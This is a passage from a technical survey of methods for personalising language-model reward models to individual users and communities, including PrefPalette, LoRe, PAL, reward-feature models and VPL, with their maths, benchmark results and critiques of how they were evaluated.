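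The second benchmark has 500 scenarios from HelpSteer2, whose five rating levels are rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In both benchmarks, the correct response is the one whose human labels are closest to the target. With two responses to choose from, random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

The most informative comparison is with a system that describes the target in the prompt and lets the language model choose directly. The table shows accuracy with 3-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, averaged over 60 sampled targets for the moral benchmark and 50 for HelpSteer2.

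| Benchmark | Model | Target described in the prompt | Nearest scores to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Measuring the distance works better in every row, though only the last result is far above chance. The larger model helped a lot on HelpSteer2 but barely on the moral benchmark, perhaps because labels built from three annotators' rules are too coarse for better scoring to matter.

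On average, a language model that chose without seeing the target did about as well as guessing, like the ordinary reward models. Kaleido, a model that judges whether a statement supports or opposes a given value, did only slightly better when Adams and colleagues used its scores with the same distance rule.

Describing the target in the prompt worked worse as the target covered more attributes. With all five HelpSteer2 attributes, the smaller models did no better than chance. They also did poorly when the target was low on every attribute, probably because their training makes them favour good answers. The distance rule largely avoids that problem, since the model only scores the responses and doesn't choose between them.

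The details of the scoring prompt mattered less. Across all possible targets, scoring the candidates together with examples was 1 to 2 points more accurate than scoring each one separately without examples. Giving examples to the system that chooses directly didn't help.

The method is slow. On one graphics card, Adams and colleagues needed about 138 seconds per HelpSteer2 scenario with the 3-billion-parameter model, or 380 seconds when they averaged five sets of scores. Putting the target in the prompt took about 9 seconds. A developer can store the scores and reuse them for any number of targets, but this saves time only if many users choose among the same responses, and an ordinary chat produces new responses each time.

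These accuracies also depend on the assumption that users want the response nearest their target, because no users told Adams and colleagues their actual preferences.

### Learning from rewrites and community votes

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicts real choices, but by communities rather than individuals. Its data comes from Reddit, where users vote comments up or down within topic forums called subreddits. Each preference pair is two comments, with the one that has more net votes labelled as preferred. Of the 19 attributes it uses, nine describe style, such as formality, humour, sarcasm and verbosity, and ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and stimulation.

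Li and colleagues first trained a scorer for each attribute. Training on real comments would be unreliable because attributes tend to go together. Formal comments might also be longer, for example, so a scorer for formality could learn to detect length instead. To avoid this, they had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits at five levels of one attribute while keeping everything else the same. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a small model to give the higher-level version in each pair a higher score.

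On held-out rewrites, the scorers picked the higher level at least 98% of the time. This shows that they can detect each attribute as Llama expresses it, but it is weaker evidence of how well they score comments written by people. The rewrites also aren't perfectly controlled. In the paper's only full example, the neutral version has 18 words, while the most supportive version has 49 and is full of slang. A scorer trained on pairs like that could partly learn to detect length and informality.

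The preference model then combines the attributes. It computes an embedding h of the post and comment, and each attribute scorer supplies its own embedding h_a. An attention mechanism, a small network that compares h with each h_a, assigns weights α_a that add up to 1. The comment's score is a linear function of

h + γ(α₁h₁ + … + α₁₉h₁₉),

where γ is a learned number. During training, the attributes drop out more and more often, until they are missing 80% of the time. The finished model can therefore run without the 19 scorers.

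Averaged over 45 subreddits, PrefPalette predicted the more popular comment 84.9% of the time. GPT-4o got 57.9%, and Li and colleagues report the relative improvement of 46.6%, but GPT-4o answered from a prompt without training on the votes. Trained models came much closer to PrefPalette. An ordinary reward model got 80.9%, and ValueScope, which adds information about timing, got 83.7%. Adding the attribute scores to the text, without the attention step, gave 84.0%.

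The attributes improved accuracy by about 1 point. Timing alone added nearly 3 points, which shows that votes depend on more than what people think of the text. The gain from attributes varied a lot by community. In r/humor, the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. When Li and colleagues trained on comments from 2022 and tested on January 2023, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3%, still slightly above ValueScope's 68.0%.

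Averaging the attention weights over a community gives a profile of that community, and the profiles look plausible. Verbosity and stimulation rank highest in r/AskHistorians, where the rules require thorough answers. Sarcasm and directness rank highest in r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories about people who follow orders to the letter out of spite. Supportiveness has its strongest influence in a forum for people raised by narcissists.

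Unlike the attribute weights in a weighted total, these weights can't be negative, and they show how much the model draws on an attribute, not whether the community likes it. Li and colleagues checked whether the community likes an attribute separately, using correlations with votes. In r/AskHistorians, the correlation was 0.12 for length and 0.10 for human ratings of stimulation, while two attributes with low weights, security and power, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. The four correlations are in the expected order but tiny, and the human ratings covered only 100 pairs per attribute, too few to distinguish correlations of this size from zero.

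PrefPalette also brings back the averaging problem on a smaller scale. It labels each pair by the community's pooled vote, so a reader of r/AskHistorians who prefers short answers gets the same prediction as everyone else there.

### Overlapping and missing attributes

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. Nvidia's weights on the two add up to 1.45, and moving all 1.45 onto either attribute would barely change most totals. But if one response scores 4 on helpfulness and 2 on correctness, and another scores 2 and 4, the first wins by 2.9 points when all the weight is on helpfulness and loses by 2.9 when it is all on correctness. Such pairs are rare, so a user's choices will seldom show which weights are right, and the model may be badly wrong on the pairs where the weights matter.

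The weights that Go and colleagues fitted changed substantially with the model that scored the responses. On the same preference pairs, readability had a weight of 0.18 when GPT-3.5 supplied the scores and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did, while helpfulness fell from 0.25 to 0.04. Many of the features overlap, and the two models score responses differently, so the negative weight isn't good evidence that people dislike readable answers.

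Overlap between attributes also affects the distance from a target. A response that misses the target by 0.5 on both helpfulness and correctness has a squared distance of 0.5, while one that misses by 0.5 on verbosity alone has a squared distance of 0.25. Listing nearly the same quality twice gives it double weight, even if the user doesn't care about it twice as much.

Some of the overlap may come from the scorer. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites an earlier finding that when a language model scores summaries on one quality, its scores can track human ratings of a different quality more closely than ratings of the intended one. The rewrites in PrefPalette are meant to prevent this.

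Whoever writes the list of attributes also decides which distinctions a user can make. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, raters mark a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich detail, so a user who wants detail without padding can't express that with one verbosity setting. Adams and colleagues define verbosity for their model only as the amount of detail, so the model's scores and the human labels don't quite measure the same thing.

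If the list omits an attribute that a user cares about, the model can learn a false preference as well as miss the real one. Suppose a user always picks the funnier response, the list includes verbosity but not humour, and the funnier response is longer in 80% of the pairs. A regression on this user's choices will put a positive weight on verbosity and predict 80% of them correctly. That accuracy looks good, but the model will then recommend long, humourless answers to a user who doesn't care about length.

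PrefPalette keeps the general embedding h alongside the attributes, which partly protects it against gaps in the attribute list. Li and colleagues point out that their 19 attributes leave out factual correctness, which surely matters to historians, but h can still carry some information about it. However, the attribute weights then explain only part of each prediction. A system that uses only the listed scores is easier to explain, but it can't use information those scores leave out.

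Even a long list of attributes may not fully explain which response a judge prefers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used an inventory of 87 attributes to compare language models acting as judges. Judges that agreed on the measured attributes still sometimes preferred different responses. They may have weighted the attributes differently, or responded to something the inventory doesn't cover.

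## Learning shared reward directions and each user's weights

A developer can learn both the attributes and each user's weights on them from people's choices, instead of writing a list of attributes. Each learned attribute is a direction in a language model's embedding space. A response further along that direction gets a higher score, much as a more formal response gets a higher formality score, but the learned directions have no names.

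### LoRe step by step

The idea comes from recommender systems. In a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, each cell holds the reward that the user gets from the item. Each user has compared only a few items, so most of the table is unknown. A recommender can fill it in by assuming that every row is a weighted combination of a few basic rows that all users share.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this assumption to language models, where an item is a prompt with a response. No table could have a column for every item, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ responses of just ten tokens. LoRe therefore replaces the basic rows with functions that can score any text, including text that nobody has compared.

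A frozen reward model, meaning one whose parameters stay fixed during training, reads the prompt and response and outputs an embedding e(x, y). In the experiments by Bose and colleagues, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. All users share a matrix V with K columns. Each column is a reward direction, also 4,096 numbers long. Multiplying the embedding by a column, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one score, so V turns each response into K scores. User u has K weights, w_u, and the user's reward is the weighted total:

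r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With five directions, V contains 20,480 numbers, and each user adds only five more.

Training fits V and the weights of all seen users together. It computes the Bradley-Terry loss with each user's own reward, averages it over that user's preference pairs, and sums the averages across users. A user with ten pairs therefore counts as much as a user with a thousand. For a new user, the system keeps V fixed and fits only that user's K weights.

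For example, suppose the embedding has three numbers and K = 2. The columns of V are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, have embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1). On direction 1, y scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Ana weights the two directions 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben weights them 0.3 and 0.7.

| Response | Score on direction 1 | Score on direction 2 | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
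|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| y′ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.55 |

The model predicts that Ana picks y with probability σ(0.80), or 69%, and that Ben picks y′ with probability σ(0.95), or 72%. Anyone with a weight above 0.57 on direction 1 prefers y. With K = 2, the model only has to learn a new user's weight on direction 1, because the two weights sum to 1.

Bose and colleagues also describe richer versions, in which a small neural network replaces V or training adjusts part of the language model too, but they tested the simple linear version. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprocessing fault that makes their published accuracies poor evidence for that version. The mechanism is still worth understanding because several other methods share it.

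### Opposite tastes on a single direction

Suppose K = 1, so V has a single column v. Write Δ for the difference between the embeddings of y and y′. User u prefers y if w_u(Δᵀv) is positive and y′ if it is negative. If Ana prefers y and Ben prefers y′, the product of the two quantities is negative:

w_Ana · w_Ben · (Δᵀv)² < 0.

The square can't be negative, so one of the weights must be negative. Non-negative weights on one direction therefore can't represent two users who disagree about even a single pair. LoRe also requires each user's weights to sum to 1, so with only one direction every user's weight is 1 and everyone gets the same reward.

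A developer can fix this by allowing negative weights or by adding −v as a second direction. With weights a and 1 − a on v and −v, the user's total direction is

a·v + (1 − a)(−v) = (2a − 1)v.

A user with a = 0.9 gets 0.8v and a user with a = 0.1 gets −0.8v, so their tastes are exactly opposite even though neither has a negative weight. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users who often disagreed. With one direction, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing. Signed weights on one direction and LoRe with two directions both reached 89%.

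The same limit applies with more directions. A user's reward in LoRe is a weighted average of the K scores, so if every direction scores y above y′, every possible user must prefer y. Training therefore has to find directions that rank two responses differently whenever users disagree about them. The weights also can't make a user's preferences stronger without changing the balance between directions. Someone with Ana's taste who chose more consistently might need weights of 1.6 and 0.4, which LoRe doesn't allow because weights must add up to 1.

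### Why a learned direction may have no meaning

Nothing in the training loss favours directions that correspond to styles, so the columns of V may not represent recognisable attributes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which extends this family of methods, nevertheless describes each learned function as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality.

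The loss depends on V and w_u only through their product. Take any K × K matrix R that has an inverse, replace V by VR, and replace every w_u by R⁻¹w_u. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u,

so every reward, every predicted choice and the loss stay the same.

In the small example, suppose direction 1 happened to measure detail and direction 2 plainness. If we replace them with their sum and difference, the new directions measure "detail plus plainness" and "detail minus plainness". Ana's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and Ben's become 0.5 and −0.2. On the new directions, y scores 2 and 2, which gives Ana 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.60, the same as before. Ana's and Ben's other rewards don't change either. More data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two versions, because both predict every choice equally well.

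LoRe would rule out this change because Ben's new weight is negative. Its constraint on the weights reduces the number of possible choices for V, but there can still be more than one. If Ana and Ben are the only users, the developer could use Ana's total direction as the first column of V and Ben's as the second. Ana's weights would then be 1 and 0, Ben's would be 0 and 1, and the predictions would stay the same. Both the original and new columns satisfy LoRe's rules, but they measure different things.

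Enough choices from a user can still determine that user's total direction, V w_u, as far as the comparisons cover it. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret total directions rather than single columns of V. They point out that a suitable R can give a column any similarity to a concept such as formality without changing any prediction. Named attributes don't have this problem, since human ratings or a scoring prompt define what each score measures before anyone fits the weights.

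### Users as mixtures of ideal points

PAL, the method that Chen and colleagues built on Coombs's ideal-point model, learns target levels in place of weights on directions. In its first version, PAL-A, the model learns K prototype points, p₁ to p_K, that all users share. Each user's ideal point is a mixture of them,

a_u = w_u1 p₁ + … + w_uK p_K,

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model also learns a mapping f, a small neural network that moves responses and ideal points into a space where distance should match how different people find two responses. The user prefers whichever response is closer to their ideal point in that space.

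In the earlier vaccine example, suppose the prototypes are (0.9, 0.2), very detailed but hard to follow, and (0.2, 0.9), easy to follow but not detailed, and that f changes nothing. A user who weights the prototypes equally has an ideal point of (0.55, 0.55). Response B, which scored 0.6 on both attributes, is the closest to that point, at a squared distance of 0.005. Response D, which scored 0.95 on both, is the furthest, at 0.32.

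Every ideal point in this example lies on the line between the two prototypes, so the model can't represent a user who wants 0.9 on both attributes. The best it can do is place them at (0.55, 0.55), where it predicts that they dislike D. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalise to new users who fall outside the region its prototypes span.

The second version, PAL-B, makes the user's preference depend on the prompt. Each prototype is a function g_k that takes the prompt and outputs a direction, and the reward is the product of the response's embedding and the user's mixture of those directions. One prototype could score short answers higher for recipe questions and long answers higher for history questions. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their own general formula, because the user's weights still multiply K shared scores. The argument about opposite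 tastes therefore also applies to PAL-B, so if every prototype scores y higher, y must get the higher reward for every user.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL-B on summaries of Reddit posts and compared it with personalised DPO, which trains the language model itself with an added representation of each user. PAL fitted each new user's weights from ten comparisons supplied by that user.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
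|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, separate users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The 36-point advantage for unseen users came from a test that was easy in one important way, because its labels were based on the summaries' lengths rather than readers' opinions. The majority group always preferred the longer summary and the minority preferred the shorter one, so a program that counted words and knew the user's group would get every pair right. Ten comparisons are more than enough to work out a new user's group, but personalised DPO treated all new users alike, so it couldn't do this. The experiment is good evidence that PAL can find two hidden groups and place new people in them, but little evidence about people whose preferences are mixed and inconsistent.

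PAL also predicted about 70% of real choices between generated images, compared with 68% for the best earlier model. But Chen and colleagues say PAL could beat earlier models on these choices even with a single prototype, which gives all users the same ideal. They suspect the annotators agreed too much for personalisation to matter, partly because strict instructions told them what to look for. To create disagreement, they added red or blue filters to some images and invented two groups of users, one that preferred red and one that preferred blue. With equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a shared reward model reached 75.4%.

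They also prove a bound on how PAL-A's error falls with more data when f is linear. For a new user who supplies m comparisons, the error from estimating their weights shrinks like √(K/m). The number of comparisons needed from each user therefore grows with the number of prototypes, K, and not with the embedding length, D, which is often in the thousands. The error from learning the shared mapping and prototypes becomes small only when the number of seen users is large compared with D². If D is 1,000, that means well over a million users, and PRISM has 1,500. The bound explains why sharing the mapping reduces the number of comparisons each user must supply, but it doesn't guarantee good results on datasets of the size researchers have.

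### Reward features and the number of raters

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues uses the same formula as LoRe. They replace the last layer of a reward model with K outputs, φ₁(x, y) to φ_K(x, y), and a user's reward is the weighted sum of these features. They note that the same architecture was developed independently for LoRe and PReF, another method from 2025. Unlike LoRe, the reward-feature model allows negative weights, so one feature is enough for users with opposite tastes. Training also adjusts the whole language model that computes the features.

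After training, the features stay fixed, and fitting a new user's weights is a logistic regression on the differences between feature scores. This problem is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. That is useful when a user has given ten or twenty comparisons and the system must fit the weights with no one supervising the fit.

Before building the model, Barreto and colleagues asked how reliably a set of raters represents everyone else. Suppose m raters each make n comparisons. Scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, let A be how much the loss varies within one user (averaged over users), and let B be how much the average loss varies between users, both measured as variances. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's loss on the raters' data and its true loss on the whole population is at most

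(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The number of comparisons per rater, n, divides only A, so as n grows, A/n goes to zero but B does not change. Even unlimited comparisons from the same raters leave an error that only more raters can reduce, because those raters may not be typical. The bound goes to zero as the number of raters grows, even with one comparison each.

To see the size of the effect, take A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. These values are only for illustration.

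| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.274 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.273 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person, drawn at random. Barreto and colleagues suggest using this as a guide where recruiting that many raters is practical.

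However, a reward-feature model needs several comparisons from at least some raters to learn features that people share. If each rater makes only one comparison and can have any weights, training can choose weights that explain each rater's single choice. Almost any features would then fit the data perfectly, so the choices would reveal almost nothing about which features are useful. The bound is a strong reason not to collect thousands of comparisons from a handful of people, but a weaker reason to collect only one from each person.

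Barreto and colleagues tested the model with simulated users on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training pairs. They defined 13 features that a program can compute exactly, such as the response's length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. A user always picks the response with the higher total score. The model was not given these features and had to learn its own from the users' choices.

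Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their other choices. Training on more raters improved accuracy, as the bound suggests. Accuracy barely fell when users' tastes became more varied, as long as the model had at least 32 features. A shared reward model did much worse on varied populations.

Part of the gain seems to come from training with user labels. The shared reward model was trained on the same choices without those labels, and refitting only its last layer for each new user did no better than leaving it unchanged. Its training had apparently discarded the information that distinguishes users, so refitting couldn't recover it. Networks that combined features and user weights in more complicated ways also did badly, probably because they had too many parameters to fit from ten comparisons.

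The users in this experiment were perfectly consistent and had weights on a fixed set of features, as the model assumes. A more demanding test used existing reward models as users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another dataset of prompts and responses. The researchers held out each reward model in turn, trained on the others, and fitted the held-out one from 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. However, the researchers had first removed every pair on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority. That makes sense for a test of personalisation, but it makes the advantage larger than it would be on ordinary prompts, where most of the reward models agree.

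### Whether the users differ in enough ways

Even a large number of raters is not enough to learn the separate features if the raters differ only in how strong their preferences are. Suppose responses have two hidden features, and every user's weights are a positive multiple of (1, 0.2). All users then rank responses by feature 1 plus a fifth of feature 2, so the model can learn only that combination from their choices. If a new user cares only about feature 2, the model cannot reliably measure it.

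Kang's condition that users differ in enough ways is meant to exclude such cases. It requires the users' weight vectors to span every direction in feature space along which an error could change some user's best response. Spanning the whole space is sufficient, and the vectors do so when the average of λ_i λ_iᵀ over users is invertible, where λ_i is user i's weight vector. Users with weights (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) satisfy this, but users with (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.4) don't.

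Kang measures performance by regret, the reward a user loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't the user's best one. In the online setting, a simple learner repeatedly refits the model to all choices so far and uses it to generate the next responses. If the condition holds, this learner's total expected regret stays bounded. If it doesn't, every learner in a broad class has a worst-case total regret of at least a constant times log T after T rounds. This lower bound grows slowly, doubling between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, but without limit. In the offline setting, where all the data is collected in advance, reaching an expected regret of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in regret requires the same number of extra comparisons.

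The theorems rest on some strong assumptions:

- There is a finite set of users, who keep returning.
- Every reward is exactly a weighted total of shared features.
- The set of models under consideration is closed and bounded, and rewards vary continuously between responses.
- For nearly every prompt, each user's best response beats all the others by at least some fixed margin.
- In the offline setting, the responses come from the starting model.

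The margin is the hardest assumption to accept for language, because changing one word of the best response usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang defends it by treating differences too small for people to notice as ties.

Kang's offline proof also seems to leave the logarithmic lower bound with no cases to apply to. The proof uses only the regularity assumptions, not the condition on users, and shows that any model with at least a given amount of regret must predict choices measurably worse than the true model does. But if the condition on users failed, as the lower bound requires, some models with substantial regret would make predictions arbitrarily close to the true model's. Both can't be true, so it appears that the condition can never fail when the other assumptions hold.

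This is to be expected, because if a feature doesn't affect the reward of anyone in a fixed group, getting it wrong can't change the best response for any of them. Diversity matters for people outside the group, like the new user who cares only about feature 2, and the theorems don't cover those people.

Kang's simulations don't answer the question, because they include only populations that satisfy the condition. In the online runs, ten simulated users had weights on ten hidden features, and regret levelled off. In the run where it levelled off soonest, the last mistake came after about 103,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. Even when regret is bounded, learning can take far more comparisons than real people would tolerate.

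### Making the directions readable

If many sets of directions predict choices equally well, a developer can add a rule that prefers the readable ones. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a mixture-of-experts reward model. Each expert is a reward direction applied to a frozen model's embedding. A small network called a router sets the experts' weights, as the gate does in ArmoRM. The reward has the same form as in LoRe, except that the weights initially depend on the prompt and not on the user. Unlike ArmoRM's scores, the experts have no names at the start.

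The training objective adds three penalties to the usual loss. A sparsity penalty pushes the router to give most of the weight to one expert for each prompt. A balance penalty keeps the router from choosing the same expert for every prompt. A diversity penalty discourages correlation between the experts' scores so that the experts don't all learn the same reward.

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether the experts became interpretable by training five of them on people's preferences between Reddit replies. The posts came from 16 forums, which they grouped into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories, but the model didn't see these categories. They then labelled each expert with the most common category among the prompts where it received the most weight.

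| Measure | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
| Share of an expert's top prompts in its category | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's accuracy in its category, relative to the average expert | −0.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 70.2% |

With the penalties, the model put 99% of the weight on the professional expert for a question from a flat owner whose neighbours kept calling the police about noise. The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which left the model slightly below an ordinary reward model at 70.7%. On a larger mixture of preference data with 20 experts, accuracy fell by only about 1 point. A language model wrote descriptions of those experts from their top prompts, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and five human annotators rated the prompts in each group as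 more coherent than those from the models without the penalties.

These descriptions identify the prompts an expert handles but not what it rewards in a response. For example, a high weight on the competition mathematics expert doesn't show whether a user wants full working or a short answer. The experts are easier to interpret than LoRe's columns, but they aren't equivalent to named attributes such as formality.

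Separating the experts made them more useful for adaptation. Wang, Mu and colleagues kept the experts fixed and updated only the router, using 50 choices that followed a single criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. The choices came from a dataset in which the preferred response reverses when the criterion changes. With the penalties that separate the experts, average accuracy over seven criteria rose by 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%. Without the penalties, the same architecture gained 9.6 points, reaching 53.5%. For humour, accuracy with the penalties rose from 30% to 81%.

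The limit on non-negative weights may explain this. When the experts are similar, so is any weighted average of them, and the router can't move far from the general preference. The router has more choice when the experts often disagree. The gains were indeed largest on criteria where the unadapted model did worst.

A single criterion, such as humour, is much easier to learn than a person's overall preferences. On PersonalLLM, where each simulated user's preferences combine several reward models, adapting the router raised accuracy by 2.5 points with the penalties and lowered it by 0.7 points without them.

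## Placing a new user from a few comparisons

Wang, Mu and colleagues used 50 choices to adapt their router to a single criterion, but few people would answer 50 questions before using a chatbot. With only ten or so answers from a new user, a system has to make better use of what it learned from earlier users. Developers have tried training a network to read the answers, choosing more informative questions, and initializing each user's weights so that they adapt quickly. All three methods need training data that shows which choices came from the same person.

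### Reading the answers with an encoder

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder, a network that turns a user's past choices into a user vector z. For a new user, their method, VPL, computes z in one pass through the encoder, without fitting any parameters.

A language model first converts each prompt and response into an embedding. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into a summary, and an attention layer merges the summaries. The system uses the result to get a mean and a variance for each entry of z, then draws z from the Gaussian distribution they define. A large variance means the user's answers leave that entry uncertain. A decoder network takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs the reward r(x, y,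 z). The decoder doesn't have to compute a weighted sum, so z can affect the reward in more complicated ways than the weights in LoRe can.

Write D_u for user u's choices and q(z | D_u) for the distribution that the encoder outputs. For a pair in which the user chose y over y′, training maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z))] − β · KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over users and their pairs. The first term is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the choice, averaged over draws of z from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior p(z), the distribution the model assumes before it sees any answers. This is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each entry. KL is the same divergence that keeps a policy close to its starting model in RLHF, and β sets the size of the penalty.

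For one entry with mean μ and variance v, the divergence is ½(μ² + v − log v − 1). It is zero when μ = 0 and v = 1, and about 0.60 when μ = 1 and v = 0.5. Moving z away from the prior therefore helps only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also keeps the encoder from giving each training user an isolated region of the space, which would leave the decoder without a useful reward for a new user whose z falls between those regions.

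Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for several attributes. In UF-P-2, one type of user picks the more helpful response and the other picks the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds a type that favors following instructions and a type that favors truthfulness. VPL received each user's answers to two to eight questions from a fixed set. Using GPT-2, a small language model, it predicted 74.8% of choices on UF-P-2 and 61.5% on UF-P-4, compared with 49.8% and 53.5% for a shared reward model. The shared model was bound to do badly because they had removed the pairs on which all types agreed.

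VPL tolerated some inconsistency in users' answers. It still beat the shared model when the researchers flipped a quarter of each user's answers at test time. When they flipped half, which leaves the answers with no information, VPL did about as well as the shared model.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Choices reveal only differences in reward, which causes problems when one policy has to learn from many users' rewards. If a user chooses consistently, even the size of those differences is hard to determine. Suppose a user nearly always follows the same ranking of three responses. Rewards of 0, 5 and 10 predict the choice between neighbouring responses with probability 0.993, and rewards of 0, 50 and 100 predict it with probability almost 1. Both sets fit the data well, but a user assigned the second could dominate the training of the shared policy.

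Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of VPL's rewards varied greatly with z. Their fix is to replace each reward with the average probability that the user prefers the response to the others in a sample:

r̃(x, y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)).

This always lies between 0 and 1. Both sets of rewards above become approximately 0, 0.5 and 1. The new reward is again the Borda count, but calculated for one user at a time, so it can't favour a compromise that nobody wanted. But it discards some information about how strongly a user feels.

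The fix improved success rates in a simulated maze where an agent had to reach each user's preferred location. A simpler option, dividing the rewards by their average, failed badly. For language models, Poddar and colleagues tested only how well the rewards predict choices and didn't train a policy on them.

### When the user vector stops carrying information

VPL's encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every user. The decoder can then learn to ignore z, which leaves a shared reward model. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with encoders of this kind. Kim and Kim (2026) found it in VPL in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

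They suggest two causes for the collapse. First, people's choices are noisy and the texts are complex, so z is an unreliable signal early in training. Second, the decoder sees the whole prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices without z. On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights they tried, the smallest being β = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Their diagnostic is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste, whose vector should be very different. In a working encoder, the mean of z changed sign, so that 0.8 would become about −0.8, and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed encoder the mean also stayed the same. The test needs no new data, and it caught a failure even on Pets, a toy dataset in which two types of user disagree only about whether dogs are better than cats. VPL's encoder separated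 the two types with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Kim and Kim turned the mirror pattern into a training signal. Write μ and μ_swap for the encoder's means before and after the swap, and ℓ and ℓ_swap for the logarithms of its variances. They add a guidance loss,

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and η balances the two parts. The loss is zero when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. If the swap changes nothing, the first part is 1.

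The repair also replaces VPL's Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. After drawing z, the system shifts and rescales it in two steps, using extra information c from the encoder. It splits c into (c − c_swap)/2, which changes sign under a swap and controls the shift, and (c + c_swap)/2, which stays the same and controls the rescaling. This split helps preserve the mirror pattern. The decoder then uses z to rescale and shift the response's embedding, so that a clear user vector can affect the reward strongly and an uncertain one weakly.

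| Dataset | Llama model | Shared reward model | VPL | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-2 | 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UF-P-4 | 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UF-P-4 | 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The gain is 4 to 5 points on UF-P-4 but only about 1 point on UF-P-2. These accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier ones from Poddar and colleagues, since the shared model gets 62% on UF-P-2 here and got 50% in their results.

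Kim and Kim also counted active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, the share of active units rose from 0% to 96%. But active units don't guarantee better predictions. On UF-P-2, about 90% of VPL's entries were active in the runs shown in the table, yet VPL predicted users' choices no better than the shared model.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the flexible distribution. With the larger model on UF-P-4, the guidance loss alone left accuracy at 57.2%, with no active units. The flexible distribution alone reached 59.1%, and adding either the guidance loss or the new decoder raised that to about 62%. The decoder mattered more when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels, with accuracy at 61.4% with it and 58.1% without it.

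The test most relevant to placing new users gave the smaller model only two to four pairs per user. The repaired method then scored 58.1% on UF-P-4 and the shared model scored 56.9%, so the repaired method's advantage fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

### Asking more informative questions

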